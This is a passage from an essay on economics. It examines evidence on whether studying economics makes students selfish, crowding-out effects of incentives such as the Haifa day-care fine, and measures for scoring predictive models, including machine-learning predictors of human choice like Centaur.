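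Jones also complains that textbooks often treat utility as happiness. A student who believes this, and learns that people maximise utility, adopts what Sen called definitional egoism without noticing. Ianulardo and Stella, in *Theoretical and ethical reductionism and the neglect of subjectivity in economics*, quote a later edition of Lipsey and Chrystal in which the consumer seeks "maximum satisfaction, or well-being, or utility", as if these were the same thing.

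Jones thinks consistency is too mathematical for beginners. The proofs may be, but a simple example about fruit is enough to explain transitivity.

Advanced textbooks do contain the axioms. In *Promoting Social Norms via Microeconomics Teaching*, Buchter (2020) examined three that leading departments use. Some of their models allow people to care about others, but the books never mention this. One begins by describing economic activity as the interaction of agents "pursuing their private interests". Buchter argues that readers will take these words in their ordinary sense, because the textbooks don't warn them that economists might use "private interests" to include whatever a person is interested in.

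Nine books are a small sample, and Jones and Buchter used their own judgment to choose them. But Girardi (2024), who teaches economics, agrees in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that almost all undergraduate models are still based on self-interest, and he attributes this mostly to inertia.

### Do economics students behave differently?

In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported a public goods experiment in which first-year economics graduate students put 20% of their money into the common pot, while the other participants put in an average of 49%. Marwell and Ames also asked what a fair contribution would be. Three-quarters of the other participants said half or more. More than a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave an answer too complicated to classify.

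Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The other players were school pupils and undergraduates, and half of them were female. Graduate economics classes were mostly male, and men tend to cooperate less in such games.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran their own test with a prisoner's dilemma in "Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?" (1993). Two students got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected, and a lone defector got $3 while the other got nothing. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60% of the time and other students 39%. After controlling for sex, year of study and the conditions of the game, majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect. But the gap almost disappeared when students could make each other unenforceable promises to cooperate,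 with majors defecting 29% of the time and the others 26%.

Frank and colleagues also sent a questionnaire about charity to 1,245 American professors, and 576 gave usable answers. Among economists, 9.3% gave nothing to charity, compared with 1.1% to 4.2% in the other groups of disciplines. The difference amounts to only a few people, since seven of the 75 economists gave nothing and the other disciplines' rates would predict one to three. The economists gave 91% of what Frank and colleagues estimated people with their incomes would give, and they did slightly more volunteer work than average.

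Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2023), in *University students, economics education, and self-interest*, reviewed 29 studies and found that in 18 of them students of economics or business were significantly more self-interested than other students. The reviewers rated 21 of the 29 as having a high risk of selection bias. Most of the studies also observed students only once, so they cannot show whether economics made these students selfish or whether selfish students chose economics.

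### Selection or training?

To tell whether economics courses make students less generous or attract less generous students, researchers can test the same students before and after a course and compare the change with the change among students of another subject. In an invented example, economics students give away £4 in September and £3.50 in December, while nutrition students give £5 and then £4.50. The economics students give less both times, but both groups' giving falls by 50p, so the course has had no effect. If the economics students had dropped to £3, we could attribute the extra 50p fall to the course, provided that nothing else had affected only one group.

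Frank and colleagues asked students in three introductory classes at Cornell University, in September and again in December, what they would do if a supplier forgot to bill them for a computer, or if they found an envelope with $100 and the owner's address. The shift towards less honest answers was greatest in an economics class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma, smaller in an economics class taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and smallest in astronomy. But the students were only saying what they would do, and because each class had its own teacher, we can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the teacher.

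Frey and Meier (2003) studied real donations by students at the University of Zurich and found that business students gave less than others because of who chose to study business, not because of what they learned there. Economics students were no more selfish than the average student. Their willingness to give declined somewhat during their studies, but less than that of medical and veterinary students.

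The most direct test of whether studying textbook economics changes behaviour is *Does studying economics make you selfish?* by Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024). They followed four courses in intermediate microeconomics and one in nutrition at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where 207 of the 295 students enrolled played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. The economics students began slightly less generous than the nutrition students. But the economics courses, whatever their content, had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they expected others to be.

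This is good evidence about a semester of intermediate economics but weaker evidence about economics as a whole, because students usually take an introductory course first. If that course had already made them a little less generous, the researchers would have counted the effect as selection.

Two papers find an effect of training. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 students on a business and economics degree and found that they became less prosocial than comparable students. Younger students changed more. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, analysed games that 218 business and social work students in Berlin had played in 2010. Compared with new social work students, new business students were about twice as likely to keep everything, and business students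 in their final terms were about three times as likely. Petersen and colleagues concluded that selection and training contribute roughly equally to the difference.

The Berlin beginners and finalists were different people, so the finalists may have been more selfish from the start. But Petersen and colleagues found that the two groups of business students did not differ on questionnaires about their broader values, which suggests that the less selfish ones had not dropped out. They infer that training changes how people act in certain situations without changing their values in general. The clearest difference appeared in a game where another player had just passed along only €5 out of €15, and finalists were more willing than beginners to follow that mean example.

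A cleaner design would assign students to subjects at random, and *The Cascade Identity* (2026) suggests using Sweden's admissions lotteries to do this. A 2021 study by Chen and others came close to this in China by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-offs for university places. Petersen and colleagues report that it found no difference between economics students and others in three games, including the dictator game. On the evidence so far, selection is well established. Training probably has some effect on some students, but nobody has shown that an ordinary course reliably makes people selfish.

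### Twenty minutes before the next game

In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee used a laboratory experiment so that they could assign lessons at random. They had 276 students at Santa Clara University play four games, read a short lesson, and play the games again. One lesson taught that economists assume "all individuals are self-interested" and try to maximise their payments, and used these assumptions to analyse the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. A control lesson explained how economists design games but did not discuss how to play them. Each game had a stake of up to $20.

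| | Self-interest lesson, before and after | Control lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, ultimatum game | $8.76, $4.70 | $8.37, $7.76 |
| Lowest offer accepted, ultimatum game | $4.37, $2.65 | $4.69, $4.01 |
| Average gift, dictator game | $4.89, $3.10 | $5.07, $4.72 |
| Average contribution, public goods game | $6.99, $5.99 | $6.83, $6.45 |
| Defected, prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 82% | 63%, 74% |

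The two groups' changes differ clearly in the ultimatum and dictator games, marginally in the prisoner's dilemma, and not reliably in the public goods game. The dictator game result is the most interesting, because the lesson did not discuss that game and a dictator has no opponent to outwit. Students who gave less in it had carried over the assumption of self-interest from the other games.

The participants may only have been following instructions. Their lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and they played the next game within the hour. But a third group read a lesson under the same heading about how people actually play, including the fact that proposers in a Canadian experiment offered about 45%, and it hardly changed their behaviour. So the heading alone does not explain the result. The experiment could not show whether the effect would last until the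 following week.

The lesson was also bad advice. Proposers who had read it made lower offers, and responders' acceptance rate fell from 82% to about 66%. On average these proposers earned no more than those in the control group, while the people they were paired with earned about half as much.

The lesson Ifcher and Zarghamee called "normative" presented self-interest as part of how people *should* decide. They modelled their lessons on the style of standard textbooks. Robbins, who denied that economists assume people are rational in the sense of ethically right, would have objected to the normative lesson as strongly as Sen.

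### Worse people, or lower expectations?

Someone may defect out of greed, or only because they expect the other player to defect. Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, distinguishes three reasons why economics students might keep more for themselves: they care less about fairness, they have a different idea of what is fair, or they are more sceptical about what others will do. The third reason does not require any change in the students' ends.

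Frank and colleagues used a questionnaire to try to separate greed from low expectations of others. In an advanced economics class, 18 of 31 students (58%) said they would defect against a partner they *knew* would cooperate, compared with 34% of other students. Expectations cannot explain that difference, though it might have existed before the students took any economics.

Espín and colleagues surveyed more than 500 students. Economics students reported being more self-interested than others in their first year, and the gap remained among senior students. But only the senior economics students were more likely than others to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. The researchers concluded that people with selfish preferences tend to choose economics, and that economics then teaches them to expect selfishness in others.

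If teaching the model leads students to expect more selfishness from others without making them more selfish themselves, it may do harm through policy. Graduates may go on to write rules for citizens they assume are selfish.

### A fine for late parents

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described the best-known case of such a rule in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, often collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. Six of the ten centres in the study introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed high after they abolished the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

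Suppose, with invented figures, that a parent feels bad about keeping the teacher waiting and would pay £5 to avoid the feeling. She is late only when the extra time is worth more than £5 to her. If the centre introduces a £3 fine, an economist who adds it to the £5 expects her to be late only when the time is worth more than £8. But if she now thinks of the extra time as something she is buying, she stops feeling bad and is late whenever the time is worth more than £3. If the centre then drops the fine and the feeling does not return, she has neither guilt nor a fine to deter her. A £6 fine would have reduced lateness even without the guilt, so the danger lies mainly in small penalties that replace a strong motive with a weak one.

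Economists call this *crowding out*. Samuel Bowles, one of Girardi's co-authors, reviewed experiments of this kind in *Science* in 2008. He argued that economists go wrong by assuming that a payment or fine simply adds to whatever moral motives people already have. People may infer from an incentive that selfishness is acceptable in that situation, or that whoever set it distrusts them. They may also feel controlled, and if the incentive lasts, they may get used to acting for money. In *How the Deadly Sin of Greed Was Rehabilitated as Self Interest* (Bowles 2016), he concludes that treating citizens as knaves may lead them to act like knaves.

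The Haifa result does not show which of these things happened, or even whether morality was involved. Gneezy and Rustichini offered a second explanation that is consistent with parents being selfish. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do to persistent latecomers, and may have feared that it would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centre abolished it.

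### When incentives help

Incentives can also work alongside good conduct. In 2002 Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents on each plastic shopping bag, and use of the bags fell by about 90%. Bowles contrasts this with Haifa, where parents got a price with no explanation. The Irish government had campaigned against litter beforehand and put the money into an environmental fund, so shoppers could take the charge as a reminder of a shared purpose. On his account, the message a charge sends matters as much as the amount. Punishment by other players in public goods games may work for a similar reason, since it comes from people the free rider has let down.

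The Irish bag charge is weaker evidence than it looks, because a selfish shopper would also avoid the charge when a reusable bag is cheap. The case shows that a small payment need not destroy public spirit, but it leaves open whether the payment strengthened it.

Crowding out complicates the worst-case defence of designing rules for knaves, because the designer must also count the people whom the rules would turn into knaves. A penalty may still be the right response, but it may need to be larger, come with a reason, or apply only to repeat offenders.

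### What follows for the two models

Boitani claims that economists have had a "nocebo effect" on the public, doing harm by creating the expectation that selfish behaviour is rational and morally acceptable. The evidence from students gives this claim some support for lessons that present self-interest as the way to play, but much less for ordinary courses. The Haifa fine supports a related claim, that a policy can fail because its designer left out people's other motives.

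Both are objections to using the self-interest model, and neither shows that the consistency model is selfish. The parent who stops feeling guilty once she pays can have a stable ranking, in which being late and imposing on the teacher comes below being late and paying for it. An economist who knew that ranking would have predicted what she did. A harmful effect also doesn't make a model false. If lessons in self-interest do make students more selfish, the self-interest model will predict those students better than before, and by Friedman's test that would be a point in its favour. Buchter calls a science self-fulfilling when describing people changes them in this way.

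Andreoni and Miller recruited their students from economics courses, so their laboratory results may overstate how common completely selfish people are elsewhere.

Economists who answer critics by saying that the model is neutral about ends still have some responsibility for any effect on students' behaviour if their first-year students hear only about self-interest. They could teach the neutral version and measure what happens. None of Ifcher and Zarghamee's three lessons taught that version. A fourth could define a rational person as one whose choices are consistent, and give as its first example a player who passes every token to a stranger. If students who read it also became less generous, critics would have grounds for blaming the consistency model too.

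## How well the models predict, measured since 1991

Friedman wanted economists to judge a model by its predictions, but he gave them no way to score it. Counting correct predictions is not enough. A forecaster who says every evening that tomorrow's temperature will be between −50°C and 50°C is always right, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take a coat. The consistency model may have a similar problem, because it lets people want anything. Economists have since developed scores that reward a theory for being right and penalise it for being vague.

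### Hits minus area

Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize for his work on game theory, was interested in theories that allow some of the possible outcomes of an experiment and rule out the rest. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, scored such a theory by

m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory gets right, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. He published a full defence of the measure in 1991. A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. A theory that allows one outcome in a hundred and is always right scores 0.99.

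Suppose that 95% of people pass a test of consistency, but 90% of people choosing at random would pass it too. The consistency model then scores 0.05, the difference between the two rates. Suppose also that a narrower theory predicts that everybody divides money equally, and that 25% of people do so, compared with 1% of random choosers. This theory scores 0.24, nearly five times as much, even though it is wrong about three people in four. Neutrality about ends lowers the consistency model's score because a model that allows for egoists, altruists and ascetics also allows for most random choosers.

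The size of the price depends on the formula. Selten compared his own with two others that researchers might use.

| Score | Consistency model | Narrow theory |
|---|---|---|
| r − a | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| r/a | 1.06 | 25 |
| (r − a)/(1 − a) | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last formula reverses the ranking because it compares failure rates. 5% of people fail the consistency test, compared with 10% of random choosers, so people fail half as often.

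To choose between the formulas, Selten asked what kind of theory would maximise each one. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, which occur 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time (the figures are not Selten's). The theory with the highest r/a allows only the most common outcome. The theory with the highest (r − a)/(1 − a) allows the first three. The theory with the highest r − a allows the first two, which each occur more often than the 25% expected by chance. Selten also listed some plausible requirements for any score based on r and a, and proved that only r − a meets them, apart from changes of scale.

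### Students and shoppers

On real data, the neutral model can score higher than the self-interest model. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment with tokens, about 90% of the students passed GARP, the test of consistent choice, compared with only 22% of random choosers on eight problems. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the neutral model a score of about 0.68. The strict self-interest model, in which everybody keeps everything, fits 22.7% of the students and almost no random choosers, so it scores about 0.23.

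The consistency model did well because Andreoni and Miller designed budgets that gave people many chances to contradict themselves. Everyday spending gives people fewer. Suppose a household spends £100 on bread and milk when each costs £1 a unit. The next year bread costs £1.05 and milk £1.10, and the household spends £120. Even if it buys only milk, it gets 109 units, which it could not have afforded the year before. Its first basket therefore cannot be revealed preferred to its second, whatever the two baskets contain, and the household is certain to pass the consistency test. A household that shops at random would also be certain to pass, so the consistency model scores 0.

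When households' purchases pass a test of consistency with economic theory, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or whether almost any purchases would have passed. Tim Beatty and Ian Crawford made this point in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (2010), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011. They applied Selten's measure, which counts both the share of households that pass and how easy the test is to pass, to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They concluded that the measure can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

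### Completeness

Selten's measure does not work for every kind of theory. Many economic models are formulas with adjustable numbers, like Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy. Suppose we plot a person's gifts in two experiments as a point in a square. A formula with one adjustable number traces a curve through the square, and a curve has no area, however much it winds. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the measure therefore treats every such formula as if it ruled out as much as possible, even one that can come close to any behaviour at all.

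A second difficulty is that some things are harder to predict than others. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that a forecaster who is right 55% of the time about the direction of a share price is doing strikingly well, while an astronomer who is right 55% of the time about the movement of the Earth is doing very badly. They proposed to measure a model against the best forecast that anybody could make from the same information:

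completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − smallest achievable error).

If a naive guess has an error of 0.25, the model has an error of 0.15 and the best possible forecast has an error of 0.05, then the model has removed 0.10 of the 0.20 it could have, so it is 50% complete.

A lookup table provided an estimate of the smallest achievable error. The first data set came from 179 students in Zurich, who each valued the same 50 lotteries by stating the smallest sure payment they would take instead. Each lottery had two possible prizes, and half involved losses. The table's forecast for each lottery is the average value that other students gave it. With enough answers for each lottery, no rule that uses only the prizes and the odds can do much better.

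| Forecasting rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (the naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The naive rule values a one-in-ten chance of 50 francs at 5 francs. Expected utility, the standard economic model of risk, multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability and adds the results. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory treats gains and losses separately and distorts the probabilities. With the parameters that best fitted the students' choices, it treats a 5% chance of winning as about 10%, and a 90% chance as about 61%.

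Most of the remaining error of 67.38, compared with 103.81 for the naive prediction, comes from students who value the same lottery differently. Predicting much better would require knowing something about the student as well as the lottery. The result counts against expected utility but not against the bare consistency model, because prospect theory also gives each of these lotteries a number and so ranks them all. It breaks only the extra rule that people weigh utilities by the true probabilities.

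Fudenberg and colleagues also studied how people choose in games that are new to them. Their model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to a random opponent, and others reason a few steps further. In every game in their data, it predicted the action that earns the most against an opponent who chooses at random. Across 359 games, random guessing was wrong 66% of the time, the model 49% and the lookup table 41%, so the model was 68% complete. In games where one action was far better than the rest against a random opponent, it was 97% complete.

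A model of a selfish player with a crude belief about other people predicts first moves well. But the lookup table does not show why people chose as they did, and a generous player might often choose the same action. The gap between 68% and 97% also shows how much the score depends on which games the experimenters chose.

### What a formula could have fitted

Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledged that prospect theory might have scored 95% because it describes people well, or because a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of answers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) introduces a measure called restrictiveness to distinguish between these explanations.

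1. A computer invents many sets of answers at random, subject to a few basic rules. It might require, for example, that a lottery becomes more valuable when its prizes grow.
2. The economist fits the model to each invented set, choosing whatever numbers suit it best.
3. The error that remains, as a fraction of the naive rule's error, measures how badly the model fits that set.
4. The average of these fractions is the model's restrictiveness.

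Restrictiveness runs from 0, for a model that can fit everything, to 1, for one that never improves on the naive rule. Completeness is one minus the fraction of the error that the model leaves on real answers. A model that leaves 5% of the error on real people and 10% on imaginary ones is 95% complete, but it would have fit almost as well whatever people had done. We learn much more about people from a model that leaves 30% on real people and 80% on imaginary ones, although it is only 70% complete.

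Prospect theory is very flexible when lotteries have only two prizes, but it still has predictive content because the economists who use it also have expectations about its parameters. For instance, they expect people to give too much weight to small chances and to value money nearly in proportion to its amount. Einsiedler scored theories together with these expectations, drawing each formula's parameters from the range that earlier studies had found, rather than fitting them to the Zurich answers, and then checking the forecasts.

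The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but adding parameter values from earlier studies excluded most of what the formulas had allowed. With these values, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what they had hoped for, kept only 3%. Prospect theory with these values did at least as well as both rivals on completeness and on restrictiveness.

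Simon complained that economists get most of their conclusions from what they add to the assumption of rational choice. Einsiedler has since measured something similar for choices about risk, and found that most of the content lies in the numbers that describe people's attitudes. All of these theories still leave open what people do with the money.

### Algorithms that learn from choices

Unlike a lookup table, machine learning can predict choices about lotteries it has not seen. A flexible algorithm finds patterns in a large number of examples and applies them to new ones, without any theory of what people want. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that psychological models did better than machine learning in a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles. In a later competition, with 210 pairs of gambles to learn from, fairly ordinary algorithms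 beat the psychological theories.

Bourgin (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, blamed the early failures on a shortage of data. People's choices are so erratic that an algorithm needs many of them to distinguish patterns from noise. The paper supplied more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 decision problems. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an analysis of about 13,000 such problems. Their neural network found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, according to Oh and Gobet (2026) in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*.

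The network also reproduced part of prospect theory without being given it, including the S-shaped curve that relates money to its value. It also showed that the value people put on a prize varies with its context, in ways that no theory had yet described. Sen's diner, who wanted steak only when frog legs were on the menu, also valued an option differently depending on its context.

### Centaur

These algorithms predicted only choices between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover psychology as a whole. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary English, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and used them to retrain Meta's large language model Llama. They trained the resulting model, Centaur, on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%.

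Centaur predicted the new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the comparison was possible. If we convert the average scores into probabilities, Centaur gave about 64% to the choice a person made, and the specialised models gave about 57%. Centaur also did well on some experiments it had not seen. One was a version of a task in which people learn by trial and error which spaceship leads to treasure, with magic carpets replacing the spaceships. Centaur gave about 60% to the actual choices there, and the specialised model gave 54%. In another, a game with three slot machines, the figures were 66% and 38%, although Centaur had mostly learned from games with two.

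Critics suspected that Centaur was predicting people's choices from their earlier answers without using the task itself. This could work well because people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. Two groups of researchers removed the instructions, or left only the record of past choices, and found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy. Each group tested only four experiments.

Oh and Gobet repeated the exercise on 27 experiments. They blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but kept the rest of the text. This removed 75.7% of what their models had gained from training and left them doing worse than chance, so past choices alone cannot explain the performance. Their models were far smaller than Centaur, and the smaller of them predicted new participants in familiar experiments about as well as the larger. Results were much weaker on 18 unfamiliar experiments,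 where only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model not trained on human choices.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a different objection, that Centaur models behaviour while proposing no mechanism of thought, and that the same method could model data from any source, human or not. This objection would stand even if Centaur's predictions were perfect. It is the objection behind restrictiveness, applied to a system with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Binz and colleagues had a partial answer. In a study where people tried to guess the moves of human and artificial players in economic games, Centaur predicted 64% of the human moves and only 35% of the artificial ones, so the trained system does not predict all behaviour equally well. But retraining it on the artificial moves would presumably have reversed this result, and no finding about human beings could have shown that the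 method was wrong.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that does not will look equivalent to anyone who compares only their answers. Friedman would not have minded, since he accepted a model in which leaves behave as if they knew optics.

### New people and new lotteries

If prediction in familiar conditions is the only test, economists should be ready to replace theories of motives with systems like Centaur. The best evidence against doing so concerns unfamiliar conditions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared expected utility and prospect theory with two general-purpose algorithms on lottery valuations from 44 groups of people. One of the algorithms, a random forest, sorts lotteries many times, each time by a series of yes-or-no questions, and averages the results.

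When each method was trained and tested on the same group, the algorithms predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

Then they trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The middle nine-tenths of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest sometimes predicted as well as the theory but did much worse in its worst cases.

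An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and we fit expected utility and a simple decision tree to this one fact. People value a second lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility links the values of different lotteries, and it predicts a little under $11. The tree has no such link and was fitted only to the value $3, so it predicts $3, although the second lottery never pays less than $10.

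In the same example, theory gives no advantage if a second group values the *first* lottery at $4, because both methods predict $3 and are wrong by a dollar. Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Thirty of their groups came from a study that had used nearly the same lotteries in 30 countries, and among these groups the algorithms transferred from one group to another about as well as the economic models. This evidence suggests that theory helps more with new choices than with new people. The algorithms' disadvantage also shrank when they learned from three groups instead of one, so a larger and more varied collection of experiments might reduce it further.

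### What follows for Friedman's standard

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says that economic models are normally expected to predict less accurately than flexible algorithms, but to rule out more possible outcomes and apply better to new settings. An economist who follows Friedman can accept this and use whichever forecasts best for the task. For example, a shop can forecast next week's bread sales without a theory of how its customers choose bread.

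But Friedman also admired hypotheses that explain a great deal with very little. Prospect theory summarises the Zurich lotteries with four parameters, which a reader can inspect, dispute and apply to another problem. Hausman recommends looking inside a model as a buyer looks under the hood of a used car, but a reader who looked inside Centaur could not interpret its 70 billion parameters.

But explanation and prediction can help each other. Oh and Gobet treat their models as estimates of how much of people's behaviour is predictable, not as theories of thought. A network used this way does for a large and varied set of choices what the lookup table did for 50 lotteries. Where the network predicts a choice well and the theory predicts it badly, the theory is missing something. Kuperwajs and colleagues used this method on 82.8 million moves in a board game like noughts and crosses, and found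 that a theory of how players plan failed in ways nobody could have seen in the raw data.

Economic models can also improve machine learning. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. It forecast the prices of financial options much better than the economic model alone or a network trained only on real data. The economic model need not be true for this to work, and Friedman could have cited the result in support of his view.

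The effects of a policy change are the hardest for an algorithm to predict, because it has no examples from after the change. Andrews and colleagues mention Daniel McFadden, who in the 1970s forecast how many people would use a new railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nobody had ridden it yet, so records of past journeys included no train passengers. An economist can still make a forecast by treating each way of travelling as a combination of cost, minutes and other features, as Dorsey and colleagues did with petrol stations. The train is then a new combination of features that travellers have already weighed against one another. Andrews and colleagues add that economists could measure how far to trust such forecasts if they had enough past cases with data from before and after a change.

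This method requires knowing people's trade-offs but not their ends. Predicting the effects of some policies requires knowing both. For example, two drivers may have the same petrol receipts, though one is saving for a yacht and the other gives to famine relief. A refund on charitable gifts would change what a petrol discount is worth to the donor, but an algorithm trained only on the receipts would still make the same forecast for both drivers.

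A theory of motives can also be wrong. When day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, late pickups increased. An economist who assumed that the fine would add to the parents' guilt would have predicted a decrease.
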